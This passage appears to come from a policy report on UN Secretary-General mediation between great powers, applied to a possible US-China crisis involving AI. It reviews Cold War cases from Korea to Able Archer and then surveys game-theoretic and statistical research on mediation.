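Lie had better standing with Beijing than with Moscow. In December 1950, after Chinese troops had driven the UN forces back, he met a visiting Chinese general, Wu Xiuquan, nine times in New York. At their fourth meeting, Wu hinted that his government would welcome Lie's help in finding out the other side's ceasefire terms, and said he would rather talk to Lie than to the committee the Assembly had appointed. The talks collapsed when Wu set conditions for any negotiation, including China's seat at the UN, sovereignty over Taiwan and the withdrawal of foreign troops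 from Korea. China was winning and saw no reason to stop, while Washington first wanted the Assembly to brand China an aggressor.

By June 1951 the front had settled near where the war began. Lie circulated a memorandum proposing that the field commanders negotiate a purely military armistice and leave political questions for later. American diplomats told him it was untimely. Later that month Malik proposed much the same thing in a UN radio broadcast, and the commanders were meeting by mid-July. Lie took the credit in his memoirs. Barnes thinks he exaggerated, because Washington and Moscow had already been working towards a ceasefire for two months, partly through private visits to Malik by the American diplomat George Kennan. But neither government wanted to look as if it was suing for peace, and Barnes credits Lie's memorandum with giving them a procedure they could both accept. If he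 is right, an official whom Moscow refused to recognise could still be useful, because governments can adopt a published proposal without trusting its author.

### The airmen in China and the Peking formula

In November 1954 Peking announced that it had sentenced eleven American airmen, shot down during the Korean War, to prison for spying. Washington had no diplomatic relations with Peking, and the UN was hardly better placed to negotiate, since Taiwan held China's seat and UN forces had fought China in Korea.

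Dag Hammarskjöld, the Swedish economist who had succeeded Lie, described what he did next in a memorandum kept in the file *Peking story (American prisoners in China)*. In early December he told Henry Cabot Lodge, the American ambassador to the UN, that the United States should not seek a condemnation if it wanted the men back, because that would take negotiation and he thought the two contradictory. On 6 December Lodge returned with a new plan in which the Assembly would ask Hammarskjöld to negotiate. Hammarskjöld first considered sending an eminent Swiss, but doubted that anyone he sent would carry enough weight with Zhou Enlai, China's premier and foreign minister. Late that night he concluded that he would have to ask for a personal meeting in Peking.

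The British urged him to sound out Zhou first through their diplomat there. He declined, arguing that Zhou was more likely to refuse an indirect approach, and that a refusal would rule out a direct one.

On 10 December the Assembly condemned China and asked Hammarskjöld to seek the airmen's release. Minutes later he cabled Zhou to ask for a meeting. According to the United Nations, he based the request on his independent responsibilities under the Charter rather than on the resolution, and Zhou agreed within a week. Hammarskjöld never sent the resolution to Peking. Under this approach, later called the Peking formula, the Secretary-General negotiates on the authority of his own office when a UN body has condemned one side, and leaves the condemnation out of the talks. It let Zhou receive the head of an organisation that had just denounced his government without accepting the denunciation.

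Hammarskjöld also made sure that Zhou heard the theory behind it. Before leaving New York, he explained himself at length to a Soviet member of his staff, and Moscow passed the account to Zhou, according to the Wilson Center's *Minutes of Conversation between Premier Zhou Enlai and Soviet Ambassador Pavel Yudin* (1955). He said that a Secretary-General could not simply enforce what the majority voted for, that he had disagreed with Lie's policies, and that he would have made the trip even without a resolution. The last claim fits badly with his own memorandum, in which he thinks of the trip only after Lodge's visit. The minutes are a Chinese record of a Russian telegram, so the account may have changed along the way. But Hammarskjöld, like Thant after him, seems to have told each side the version it would find easiest to accept.

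Hammarskjöld met Zhou four times in January 1955 and came home without the airmen. Time quoted a Hong Kong newspaper's verdict that he had gone as a dragon and come back as a worm. He did not think he had failed. In *Telegram From the Representative at the United Nations (Lodge)*, Lodge reported him saying that China's ambassador in Stockholm had moved from discussing whether to release the men to discussing how.

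Peking freed the airmen at the beginning of August. *Telegram From Ambassador U. Alexis Johnson to the Department of State* describes a message from Zhou that Johnson saw over dinner with Hammarskjöld. The message attributed the release to a wish to maintain friendship with Hammarskjöld and denied any connection with the UN resolution. Zhou had an obvious motive for this explanation. That same week Johnson was opening direct talks with a Chinese ambassador in Geneva, and freeing the airmen was a good way to start them. India's envoy Krishna Menon had also been mediating, and Johnson found Hammarskjöld still touchy about him.

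Hammarskjöld's contribution is hard to judge because so many channels were open at once. But Peking did care about the formula. In October, *No Distortion of Facts Permitted* in People's Daily attacked his official report on the affair for linking the release to the Assembly's "illegal resolution". That suggests China would have found it harder to free the airmen if doing so had meant obeying the Assembly.

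This is the closest precedent for a UN official mediating between Washington and Beijing, and it took nearly eight months. The men were in prison throughout and no war over them was imminent, so Zhou could choose when to release them. An official trying the same method in an AI crisis would probably not have eight months, but could still refuse to deliver a condemnation.

### Suez and Hungary

On 29 October 1956 Israel invaded Egypt. Britain and France joined in to recover the Suez Canal, which Egypt had nationalised, and vetoed action in the Security Council. On 31 October Hammarskjöld told the Council that a Secretary-General must also serve the principles of the Charter, which many listeners took as an offer to resign. Members then expressed confidence in him. The matter went to the General Assembly, where there is no veto.

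On 4 November the Assembly asked Hammarskjöld for a plan, within 48 hours, for a UN force to supervise a ceasefire. The idea came from Lester Pearson, Canada's foreign minister. Hammarskjöld met the deadline, Britain and France stopped fighting on the night of 6 November, and the first UN troops landed in Egypt on the 15th. Britain and France stopped mainly because of American pressure. There was a run on the pound, and Washington would not help until Britain stopped fighting. The UN force let London and Paris say that they were handing a police job to somebody else. Neither could have created such a force itself, because Egypt would not have admitted it.

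Also on 4 November, Soviet tanks entered Budapest to crush the Hungarian revolution. The Assembly asked Hammarskjöld to investigate and called on the Soviet Union and Hungary to admit his observers (UN General Assembly, *Resolutions Adopted Without Reference to a Committee*). The same day, the new Soviet-backed government objected to any UN discussion of the matter, which it said belonged to Hungary alone (Kadar and Horvath, 1956, *Cablegram dated 4 November 1956 from Mr. Janos Kadar*). In December the Assembly repeated its demand by 54 votes to 10 (United Nations press chronology, 1957), but still no observers got in.

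Imre Nagy, the prime minister of the revolution's government, had tried to reach the Secretary-General in time, sending him telegrams from the parliament building in Budapest. According to the Hungarian Review's *Hungary and the UN, 1956–1963*, the man Nagy appointed as his spokesman in New York was secretly working for the Hungarian secret service.

Hammarskjöld has been criticized over Hungary. A British minister told Parliament in December 1956 that the Secretary-General had offered to go there, according to Hansard (1956), but he never went. By the following May he would not visit until a UN committee of inquiry had reported, according to Népszabadság's *Hammarskjöld Will Not Come* (1957). Egypt also took up much of his time in November. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *The 1956 Hungarian Revolution* describes the Suez invasion as diverting the world's attention and giving Moscow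 cover. But it is hard to see what he could have offered the Soviet leaders, since they had won within days and nobody was going to fight them over Hungary.

These two crises are the closest thing in the record to a controlled comparison, because the same Secretary-General had a mandate from the General Assembly in both during the same two weeks. In Egypt the invaders needed to leave and the host government wanted UN troops, whereas in Hungary the invader wanted to stay and controlled the host government.

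### The Congo and the argument about neutral men

In July 1960 the newly independent Congo asked the UN for help after its army mutinied and Belgian troops intervened. Hammarskjöld invoked Article 99, and the Security Council authorised him to give the government military assistance. That government fell apart in September, when the president and the prime minister, Patrice Lumumba, each claimed to have dismissed the other. Different groups of UN members backed each man. UN officials closed the airports and the radio station, which hurt Lumumba, whom Moscow favoured, more than his rivals.

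Later that month Khrushchev told the General Assembly that the UN should replace the Secretary-General with three officials, one each from the Western, socialist and neutral states, who would have to agree before acting. After Lumumba's murder, Moscow announced that it no longer recognised Hammarskjöld. Moscow's complaint was broader than the one against Lie. Khrushchev told the American columnist Walter Lippmann that "while there are neutral countries, there are no neutral men", so in his view replacing Hammarskjöld with someone else would not help.

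Hammarskjöld replied in a lecture at Oxford in May 1961, *The International Civil Servant in Law and in Fact* (Hammarskjöld, 1961). He starts from the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, whose officials tried to stay neutral by keeping out of politics. He says this works only where a higher authority can make the political decisions, which the Security Council often can't. It agrees on a vague text, and when the text has to be applied to a real case, the members disagree and leave the Secretary-General to interpret it. The order to assist the Congo's government offered little guidance once there were two governments. An official who then refused to act would escape criticism, but would fail to carry out a decision that the Council had properly taken and never withdrawn.

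Hammarskjöld therefore judged neutrality by conduct. He argued that an international civil servant could have sympathies and ideals but, like a judge, had to keep them from affecting his actions. He listed ways to limit personal judgement: the Charter, past resolutions, international law, private consultation with governments, and advisory committees of the states most concerned. He considered the use of any remaining discretion a matter of integrity. Two weeks later he told reporters that there was no neutral man, but there was "neutral action by the right kind of man".

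This answers the claim that fair conduct is impossible, but it doesn't help much with the rival government, which can't know an official's motives and sees only that his decisions have hurt its friends. The comparison with judges is weakest here, because a mediator needs the losing side to keep cooperating and a judge doesn't. Hammarskjöld had seen this in 1955, when he kept the majority's resolution out of his talks with Zhou. In the Congo he was carrying out a resolution with thousands of soldiers, and nearly every decision helped one faction or another.

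Khrushchev's proposed three-person office would probably have been worse. If its members had to agree before acting, it would have brought the Council's deadlock into the Secretariat, and it could hardly have sent Thant's first appeal within hours. After Hammarskjöld died in a plane crash on a Congo mission in September 1961, Moscow dropped the idea and accepted Thant as acting Secretary-General. A year later Khrushchev, who had claimed that no one could be neutral, took up a proposal from Thant within a day.

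In the lecture, Hammarskjöld also described staff on loan from governments as valuable for technical work. But he feared that a Secretariat with more than about a third of its staff on short terms would lose its independence, because their careers would depend on the governments that sent them. He also advised against giving them tasks where their nationality might embarrass them or the parties. Any UN office that borrowed AI specialists would face the same problem.

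### Vietnam

In August 1964, just after American and North Vietnamese vessels clashed in the Gulf of Tonkin, Thant suggested to Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, that Washington and Hanoi hold private talks. He put the idea to Ho Chi Minh through the Russians. The New York Review of Books reported in 1966, evidently from sources close to Thant, that Hanoi agreed within three weeks. Soviet records opened after the Cold War confirm that it did.

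Washington didn't answer for months. In January 1965 Stevenson, acting without instructions, asked Thant to propose a place for talks. Burma's ruler, Ne Win, agreed within 48 hours to host them secretly in Rangoon. At the end of the month Washington refused, saying that news of the talks would leak and ruin morale in South Vietnam. Thant remarked that governments in Saigon were falling every two months anyway. American bombing of the North began in earnest soon afterwards.

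At a press conference on 24 February, Thant made matters worse by hinting that the American government was hiding the truth from its people. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, Rusk rang him that night to complain, and said that his proposals had been "procedural" rather than "substantive". He had a point, since Hanoi had agreed only to a meeting, but the Cuban standstill had been procedural too.

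Stevenson's version came out after his death that summer. According to Time's *Non-Offers from Hanoi*, he told a journalist that someone in Washington wanted to wait until after the 1964 election, and that Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, then "flatly opposed" the attempt. This account is second-hand, and Stevenson could no longer confirm it. It is fairly clear that the administration did not want talks while Saigon was losing, and Hanoi had little reason to compromise either.

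The Soviet and Chinese governments were no more helpful. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Thant said in May 1965 that the Soviet ambassador always brushed him off when he raised Vietnam. He asked Algeria's president to sound out China, which replied that the UN had better keep out. That spring China used Britain, not the Secretary-General, to tell the United States that it was not looking for war but would fight if the bombing spread to China, and President Johnson limited the bombing accordingly.

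### The Middle East, 1967

The UN force from the Suez crisis was still on the Egyptian side of the border with Israel in May 1967. Its commander, Rikhye, had brought Thant the photographs of the Cuban missiles. On 16 May an Egyptian general asked Rikhye to pull back his troops, and on the 18th Egypt formally asked for the whole force to leave. Thant agreed the same day. The troops were there only with Egypt's consent, and India and Yugoslavia, which had supplied many of them, were ready to withdraw theirs. Israel had never allowed the force on its side.

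Thant left for Cairo on 22 May. While he was on his way, President Gamal Abdel Nasser announced the closure of the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships, a step Israel had said it would treat as an act of war. Thant proposed a two-week standstill, in which Israel would send no ships through the straits and Egypt would not enforce the closure. The proposal was very similar to his first Cuban appeal. Nasser accepted, but Israel did not, and it attacked on 5 June.

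Critics have blamed Thant ever since for giving up the force so quickly. They argue that he could have stalled for a few days, or flown to Cairo on the 17th, before Nasser had publicly committed himself to closing the straits. His defenders reply that about 3,400 lightly armed soldiers could not stay against the host's will. Both arguments are sound. Thant couldn't have kept the troops there, but he could have started talking to Nasser almost a week sooner.

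Washington and Moscow first used their 1963 hotline in a crisis during the 1967 Arab-Israeli war, to reassure each other about their fleets and intentions. They did not need Thant for this. He might have helped Egypt and Israel communicate, since they had no such line.

### Tehran and Afghanistan

In November 1979 Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage. Kurt Waldheim, Thant's successor, brought the matter to the Security Council under Article 99 and flew to Tehran on 1 January 1980. Newspapers there printed an old photograph of him with the deposed Shah's sister. Ayatollah Khomeini, Iran's leader, refused to see him, and hostile crowds met him in the streets. Waldheim then helped set up a commission to hear Iran's grievances against the Shah, which Washington could not easily have done itself. The commission went to Tehran but left in March, after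 Khomeini refused to let it see the hostages unless it first condemned the United States.

Algeria succeeded where Waldheim had failed. It had revolutionary credentials that Iran respected, and it was already looking after Iran's interests in Washington. From November 1980 its diplomats shuttled between the two governments, explaining American law to the Iranians and Iranian politics to the Americans. Iran and the United States made their promises to Algeria instead of signing an agreement with each other, and Algeria published the promises as its own declarations. Washington moved almost $8 billion of frozen Iranian money into an account at the Bank of England, which was to release it once Algeria certified that the hostages had left Iran. They left on 20 January 1981, after 444 days.

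Iran's changed situation may also explain why Algeria succeeded where Waldheim had failed. By then the Shah was dead, Iraq had invaded, Iran needed its money, and Ronald Reagan was about to take office and might offer worse terms. Waldheim had arrived in January 1980, when the hostages were still useful to Khomeini at home, and Algeria might have failed then too. But the photograph and the crowds suggest that Waldheim would have struggled even a year later.

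The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. In June 1982 Diego Cordovez, an Ecuadorian UN under-secretary-general, began indirect talks in Geneva between the Afghan and Pakistani governments. Pakistan, the main base of the Afghan resistance, did not recognise the Soviet-installed government in Kabul, so Cordovez carried drafts between delegations that would not meet. Within about a year he had most of a text, but it lacked a timetable for the Soviet withdrawal, which Moscow refused to give for years.

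Then Mikhail Gorbachev decided to withdraw from Afghanistan. Afghanistan and Pakistan signed the Geneva Accords in April 1988, with the United States and the Soviet Union as guarantors, and the last Soviet troops left the following February. Cordovez did not cause Gorbachev's decision, but he had a nearly finished agreement ready, which let the Soviet Union leave under a treaty instead of simply retreating. The Afghan resistance had no part in the accords and went on fighting.

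### Able Archer

In November 1983 NATO ran Able Archer 83, an exercise in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Relations were already very bad. The Soviet Union had shot down a South Korean airliner in September, and the United States was about to deploy new missiles in Europe. Some Soviet intelligence officers apparently feared that the exercise was cover for a real attack, and Soviet forces put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on alert. Leonard Perroots, an American air force intelligence chief, saw signs of the alert and recommended not responding in kind. The exercise ended and the Soviet forces lifted the alert.

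Washington did not learn how worried Moscow might have been until months later, largely from a Soviet intelligence officer spying for Britain. Historians still disagree about how great the danger was. An official American review in 1990 took it seriously, while some historians think the Soviet leadership was never very alarmed.

Pérez de Cuéllar, then Secretary-General, knew nothing about the 1983 crisis. Iran would ask openly for his help a few months later, but in 1983 neither side complained, because one was unaware of a crisis and the other was hiding its fears. Nobody used the hotline. The false American report about the Chinese ship in spring 2026 posed the same sort of danger.

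### The cases compared

The table scores each case on the five conditions. It splits Korea into two episodes because the conditions changed between them, and includes Algeria's mediation beside Waldheim's for comparison. "Both sides" means the parties whose agreement the official needed. The last column describes only what the go-between achieved.

| Case | Both sides wanted a way out | Neither thought him partisan | Had a proposal neither could make | Knew in time | No better go-between | Result |
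| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Berlin, 1948 | No | Partly | No | Yes | No | Failed |
| Korea, December 1950 | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Failed |
| Korea, June 1951 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Helped a little |
| Airmen in China, 1954–55 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Worked, slowly |
| Suez, 1956 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Worked |
| Hungary, 1956 | No | No | No | Partly | Yes | Shut out |
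| Congo, 1960–61 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Lost Moscow |
| Vietnam, 1964–65 | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Refused |
| Middle East, 1967 | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Too late |
| Tehran, Waldheim | No | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Failed |
| Tehran, Algeria | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Worked |
| Afghanistan, 1982–88 | Yes, from about 1986 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Worked, after six years |
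| Able Archer, 1983 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Untested | Never involved |
| Cuba, 1962 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Helped at sea |

Whether both sides wanted a way out matches the result in thirteen of the fourteen rows. The exception is Able Archer, where both sides wanted to avoid war but the Secretary-General couldn't mediate because he didn't know there was a crisis. Impartiality matches the result nearly as often, but it partly depends on the first condition, because governments that don't want to stop tend to decide that the person asking them to is biased, as Johnson's officials did with Thant in 1965.

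Every success had a good proposal, but so did the Congo, Vietnam and the Middle East. A good proposal therefore seems to be necessary but not sufficient. The absence of a better go-between hardly distinguishes the successes from the failures, since nobody else was available in Hungary and that made no difference.

June 1951 fits the pattern worst. Lie's memorandum seems to have helped although Moscow despised him and the two powers were already in touch, probably because he was supplying a text for both to adopt, which takes less trust than carrying secrets or judging facts. The Congo also fits poorly, because Hammarskjöld started with an excellent reputation for impartiality and lost it by carrying out the Council's mandate. This suggests that an office meant to mediate between great powers should be wary of also enforcing decisions against one of them.

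The thirteen matches are less impressive than they look, because it is hard to judge what governments wanted without relying on what they later did. In February 1955 most observers would have said that China had no intention of freeing the airmen. On 1 November 1956 the British government seemed determined to take the canal, but five days of financial pressure changed its mind. Anyone scoring Afghanistan in 1984 would have written "No". On the evidence available when the official began, these three successes would have looked much like the failures. A Secretary-General therefore can't use the first condition to decide whether to try, since Hammarskjöld and Cordovez both started before the answer was clear.

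The cases are also a skewed sample, because historians write about crises that became famous, and a quiet telephone call that prevented a crisis may have left no record.

Among the successes, the Secretary-General helped within days only in Cuba and at Suez, where the governments he dealt with were already under heavy pressure to stop. Securing the airmen's release took almost eight months, and negotiating the Geneva Accords took almost six years.

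## Models, statistics and laboratory studies of mediation

More case histories like those from the Cold War would not settle whether a Secretary-General's help made a difference, because governments that accepted it may already have decided to stop. Researchers have studied this problem in three ways. Game theorists work out what a mediator could add if both governments reasoned carefully. Political scientists compare hundreds of crises with and without mediators. In a few experiments, students have negotiated imaginary crises at computers, some with a mediator and some without. All three approaches are relevant to a Secretary-General mediating between Washington and Beijing, who could talk to both governments but could not threaten or pay them.

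### Why rivals fight when both would prefer a deal

War destroys things, so there is nearly always some division of a disputed prize that both sides would prefer to fighting. In 1995 the American political scientist James Fearon asked why governments nevertheless fail to agree on one. One of his answers is that each government knows its own strength and resolve, has to guess its rival's, and has a reason to exaggerate its own when the rival asks. Fey and Ramsay (2010) restate this answer with numbers in *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*

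Suppose A and B are in dispute over something worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 20. A would win 70% of the time if B is weak and 40% of the time if B is strong. Only B knows which it is. A thinks there is a 30% chance that B is strong.

A weak B expects 30 − 20 = 10 from a war, so it will accept any offer of 10 or more. A strong B expects 60 − 20 = 40 and will fight rather than take less. A therefore has two sensible offers, 10 and 40.

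| A's offer to B | If B is weak (70%) | If B is strong (30%) | A's average | Chance of war |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | B accepts, A keeps 90 | B fights, A expects 20 | 69 | 30% |
| 40 | B accepts, A keeps 60 | B accepts, A keeps 60 | 60 | 0% |

A makes the low offer because its expected payoff is 69, compared with 60 from offering 40, and war follows 30% of the time even though neither side is reckless. If A had known that B was strong, it would have offered 40 and kept 60 instead of fighting for an expected 20.

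B can't fix this by saying that it is strong, because a weak B would say the same and collect 40 instead of 10 if A believed it. Economists call such messages cheap talk because the sender gives up nothing by sending them.

If A puts the chance that B is strong at q, the low offer earns A 90(1 − q) + 20q on average. That equals the safe 60 when q = 3/7, or about 43%. When B is strong, a mediator prevents the war by raising A's estimate from 30% to above 43%.

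### Why a mediator who only wants peace is not believed

Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, argued that the obvious candidate for this job, someone with no stake in the dispute, will fail at it. In his model, the mediator has her own information about B, which may be wrong. If she tells A that B will probably back down, A offers less and the risk of war rises. If she tells A that B will fight, A offers more and the risk falls. A mediator who cares only about avoiding war will therefore say that B will fight, whatever she has learned. A realizes this and ignores her. In the example, a mediator who always says "B is strong" leaves both A's estimate and the chance of war at 30%.

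Kydd's model puts the uncertainty in B's cost of fighting instead of its odds of winning, but the same argument applies. Suppose the mediator's private information about B is right 80% of the time and now indicates that B is weak. There is still about a 10% chance that B is strong. If she reports honestly, A makes the low offer and accepts that risk of war. If she lies and says B is strong, A offers 40 and there is no war.

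If the mediator also cares a little about A's share, lying has a downside for her, because it makes A hand over 30 that it probably could have kept. If a war would hurt her as much as it hurts A, she will be honest as long as she values A's share at least about 8% as much as A does. If a war would hurt her ten times as much, the figure rises to 77%. So the more a mediator wants to avoid war, the more she has to favour A before A can believe her. This is a problem for a Secretary-General, whose job is to prevent war.

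Kydd gives two good examples. In 1982 Alexander Haig, the American secretary of state, sent an envoy to warn Argentina's ruler, Leopoldo Galtieri, that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. Galtieri said "The British won't fight" and asked why he was being told this. The warning was true, but Haig sympathised with the British and would have given it even if it were false. In June 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade, where Russian sources say he told Slobodan Milošević to take the threat of a NATO ground invasion seriously. Russia was on Serbia's side, so Milošević had reason to believe the warning, and he accepted NATO's terms.

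Two cases picked to illustrate a theory do not test it, though. Kydd cites Andrew Stigler's rival reading that Moscow no longer sided with Milošević by then and that the invasion threat did not matter much. Kydd also draws on Christopher Gelpi's statistics for crises between 1918 and 1988, in which the state challenging the status quo did worse when it was allied to the mediator. That fits the idea that mediators can persuade their friends to make concessions, but many of Gelpi's mediators were great powers, which could have pressured their allies instead.

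The argument also explains why good mediators are rare. Haig could judge British intentions because he had worked with British officials for years, but that same history made him useless to Galtieri. The ideal person to warn Beijing that Washington was about to act would be a friend of Beijing who knew Washington intimately, and few such people exist.

Kydd models a single encounter, so he leaves out one reason for a mediator to be honest, which is the expectation of being needed again. *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation*, by Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues, builds on his model and argues that mediators from democracies are more believable because a free press is more likely to expose their lies. Dealing with the same governments for years should make a Secretary-General more believable in a similar way. However, this effect depends on lies coming out, and historians learned only from the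 archives what Hammarskjöld had told Zhou and whose draft Thant had sent Khrushchev.

### What a neutral mediator can add

Kydd assumed that the mediator already knew something about B, but Fey and Ramsay asked how she would have learned it. If she learned it from B, the same problem arises, because a weak B has as much reason to lie to a mediator whom A trusts as to A. If A does not trust her, B can safely tell her the truth, but she can't use it to persuade A.

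They turned this into a theorem. It assumes that the two governments are unsure about each other's costs of fighting, that either can always reject a settlement and fight, and that the mediator has no information except what they tell her and no power to reward or punish. Under those conditions, the governments can reach exactly the same outcomes through her as they could by talking directly, whatever her preferences.

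The proof replaces the mediator with a lottery. Each government announces a random number between 0 and 1 and says how bad a war would be for it. The governments add their random numbers and use the fractional part of the sum to pick an outcome, with the same probabilities the mediator would have used. If either government chooses its number at random, the result is random, so the other cannot rig the draw.

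The theorem does not cover mediators who know something the parties don't. Fey and Ramsay's example is the American official Robert Gates, who visited India and Pakistan during their 1990 crisis and shared findings from American intelligence and war games about what a war would bring. In the worked example, if inspectors could establish for certain whether B was strong, A would offer 40 if it was and 10 if it wasn't. The chance of war would fall to zero, and A's average would rise from 69 to 81. Evidence that was right 80% of the time would still cut the chance of war to 6%. Below about 64% accuracy, A would make the low offer whatever the report said, so the investigation would have no effect.

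This works for facts but not for intentions. Engineers might establish that an AI system has stopped running, or that a cyberattack came from a particular data centre, but no inspection can show whether a president would really order a strike.

The example also shows why B might refuse inspectors. A strong B gets 40 whether it fights or A learns the truth and makes the smallest offer B will accept, so the whole gain goes to A. Somebody has to propose terms that share the gain before B lets inspectors in.

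A more hopeful theory comes from Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015), in *Mediation and Peace*. Their mediator starts out knowing nothing, favours nobody and can't enforce anything, but she talks to each side in private and keeps what she hears to herself. Take two rivals, each equally likely to be strong or weak, and a prize of 100, of which a war would destroy 20. Evenly matched rivals expect 40 each from a war, while a strong one facing a weak one expects 64. Working through the paper's formulas, the best mediator behaves as follows:

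- If both say they are weak, she proposes 50–50.
- If one says it is strong and the other weak, she proposes 64–36 about 69% of the time and 50–50 otherwise.
- If both say they are strong, she proposes 50–50 about 43% of the time. Otherwise she walks out, and they fight.

War breaks out 14% of the time with this mediator, compared with 21% under the best simple exchange of messages between the rivals themselves.

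The mediator makes the difference by hiding information. A strong government that receives a 50–50 proposal can't tell whether its rival is weak or strong. It would fight if it knew the rival was weak, but given the odds of each, it expects exactly 50 from a war, so it accepts. A weak government can therefore admit its weakness more safely to the mediator than to its rival, because the rival will sometimes never find out. The walkouts are meant to stop weak governments from claiming to be strong.

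Hörner and colleagues trace their disagreement with Fey and Ramsay to what governments hide in each model. In Fey and Ramsay's model, governments hide how much a war would cost them, and in the newer one they hide how likely they are to win it. Both kinds of secret would arise in an AI crisis, where a government could conceal its strength by hiding how far its AI programme has got, or its resolve by hiding whether it would really bomb a rival's data centre.

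The result depends on a mediator who can keep secrets and is prepared to walk out. Hörner and colleagues concede that without a firm commitment to quit, mediation may do no better than direct talks. Both requirements are awkward for a Secretary-General, who would probably not abandon two nuclear powers to a war to discourage bluffing in future crises, and the two governments would know that. The comparison also covers only one or two rounds of direct messages, and longer talks might reduce mediation's advantage.

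Making proposals requires less of the mediator. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the American economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if the two could not arrange it beforehand. Many picked the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all picked noon. He called such conspicuous choices focal points, and noted that a mediator can create one by making a striking suggestion.

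Suppose A knows that B is strong. Any division that gives B between 40 and 80 is better than war for both, but they can still fight because each holds out for a different number in that range. If a mediator proposes 55, both have a number to settle on. Neither has to believe anything the mediator says about the other, so the mediator's bias does much less harm. Lie's armistice memorandum of June 1951 may have worked this way. Kydd accepts that cheap talk works well where the parties mainly need to coordinate, and Fey and Ramsay exclude such situations from their theorem. A standstill is partly a coordination problem, because two governments that both want to stop still need to agree on what counts as stopping and when it starts.

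Mistrust is a different obstacle, which Kydd analysed in a 2006 article. A government may want to sign an agreement but fear that the other side will cheat. Suppose A gains 10 from a mutual pause in training AI models if B observes it, and loses 30 if B cheats. A will sign only if it is at least 75% sure that B will comply. A should discount the word of a mediator who favours B or who wants a signature above all else, because either would vouch for B regardless. A mediator whose gains and losses from the pause were in the same proportion as A's would vouch for B only if she were at least 75% sure herself, and she could have those stakes without favouring either side. She would still need some way of knowing whether B can be trusted, such as inspectors.

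A neutral mediator can also make it possible for rivals to talk at all. Fey and Ramsay mention countries without embassies in each other's capitals, such as the United States and Iran, and the secret talks Norway hosted between Israelis and Palestinians when Israeli politics ruled out open ones.

### What the crisis statistics show

The main data source is the International Crisis Behavior project, which records crises from 1918 onwards. It defines a crisis as a situation in which a government's leaders see a threat to basic values, limited time to respond and a higher chance of fighting, which is close to what an AI crisis would be. Hörner and colleagues quote figures showing that third parties mediated 30% of the crises between 1918 and 2001, and 46% of those after 1990.

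Wilkenfeld, Asal and colleagues compared mediated and unmediated crises in *Mediating International Crises* (2003). Mediated crises more often ended in compromise and in formal agreements, and tension between the rivals tended to fall in the longer run.

Beardsley, Quinn and colleagues (2006) asked whether the mediator's style mattered, using the project's crises of 1918 to 2001. Researchers usually distinguish three styles. In facilitation, the mediator carries messages and hosts talks, which is roughly what the UN calls good offices. In formulation, she also proposes terms. In manipulation, she uses threats and rewards. Manipulation did most to produce a formal agreement and calm the crisis, while facilitation did most to reduce tension between the rivals afterwards. A 2017 literature review for EBA, a Swedish expert group on foreign aid, found much the same pattern across a wider range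 of studies, with coercive mediators getting agreements faster and gentler ones tending to get agreements that last longer and satisfy the parties more.

In 2008, Burcu Savun published estimates of how a potential mediator's information is related to the chance that it will step in and the chance that it will succeed. She scored each mediator's information by its embassies in the disputing countries, its trade with them and its alliances with them. Fey and Ramsay reproduce her estimates.

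| Mediator's information | Chance of mediating | Chance of success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| Low | 5.3% | 6.0% |
| Medium | 23.1% | 18.2% |
| High | 55.9% | 39.7% |

A well-informed mediator was about 28 times as likely to succeed as one with no information. This is weaker support for the models than it appears, because embassies, trade and alliances also give a mediator leverage. The table therefore doesn't show whether mediators succeeded because they knew a great deal or because they could hurt the parties. The UN has no trade or alliances to offer, so it would score poorly on this measure however much its officials knew.

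Fey and Ramsay tested their theorem on 688 disputes, most of them after 1945, from the SHERFACS dataset, which divides each dispute into phases according to how close the parties are to fighting. William Dixon's earlier study of the same data had found that mediation promoted peaceful settlement, but Dixon counted partial agreements and put go-betweens, arbitrators and people who got negotiations started into one category. Fey and Ramsay separated these roles and counted only the phases in which a dispute ended.

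Go-betweens with no fact-finding behind them had no statistically significant effect on whether a dispute ended, while arbitrators and third parties who got negotiations started roughly doubled the odds that it would. Fey and Ramsay took this as support for their theorem. But the estimate for go-betweens, an increase to about one and a half times the odds, is very imprecise. The data are compatible with anything from a 40% reduction in the odds to more than a tripling. The gap between the estimates for go-betweens and arbitrators is smaller than the margin of error on either.

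Their result for "communication" matters more for a Secretary-General. The dataset uses this category for third parties who clarified the issues or provided a meeting place without taking part themselves. Communication nearly tripled the odds that a dispute would end. Fey and Ramsay fairly read this as evidence that direct talks work, but a third party had to make those talks possible, and that is the easiest service for the UN to provide.

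Beardsley (2008), in *Agreement without peace?*, found that mediation in the crises of 1918 to 2001 helped the parties settle in the short run but left them with less durable agreements in the long run. He argued that a mediator's pressure and promises give the parties reasons to sign that disappear when the mediator loses interest. His essay *Using the Right Tool for the Job* (2013) gives the Arusha Accords of 1993 as the worst example. Outside governments pushed the Rwandan parties into a deal and promised peacekeepers, but the force arrived late and was weak, and the genocide followed within a year.

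Beardsley concluded that heavy pressure is worth the later risk only when it stops mass killing that is under way or about to start. Mediators without leverage can struggle to stop the fighting in the first place. Martti Ahtisaari, a former president of Finland, helped settle the war in the Indonesian province of Aceh with no power over either side, but the 2004 tsunami and the Indonesian army's gains had already pushed the parties towards a deal. Kofi Annan, a former Secretary-General, could not make a ceasefire hold in Syria in 2012 while Russia and China blocked any Security Council threat against the government.

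The relapses matter less in some AI crises than in others. If an AI system has broken into a foreign ministry and the two governments need three days to establish that it was an accident, an agreement that would fall apart in a year is good enough. In an arms-race flashpoint, the rivalry outlasts the agreement, and a pause that one side accepted only under pressure would probably break down as the agreements Beardsley studied did.

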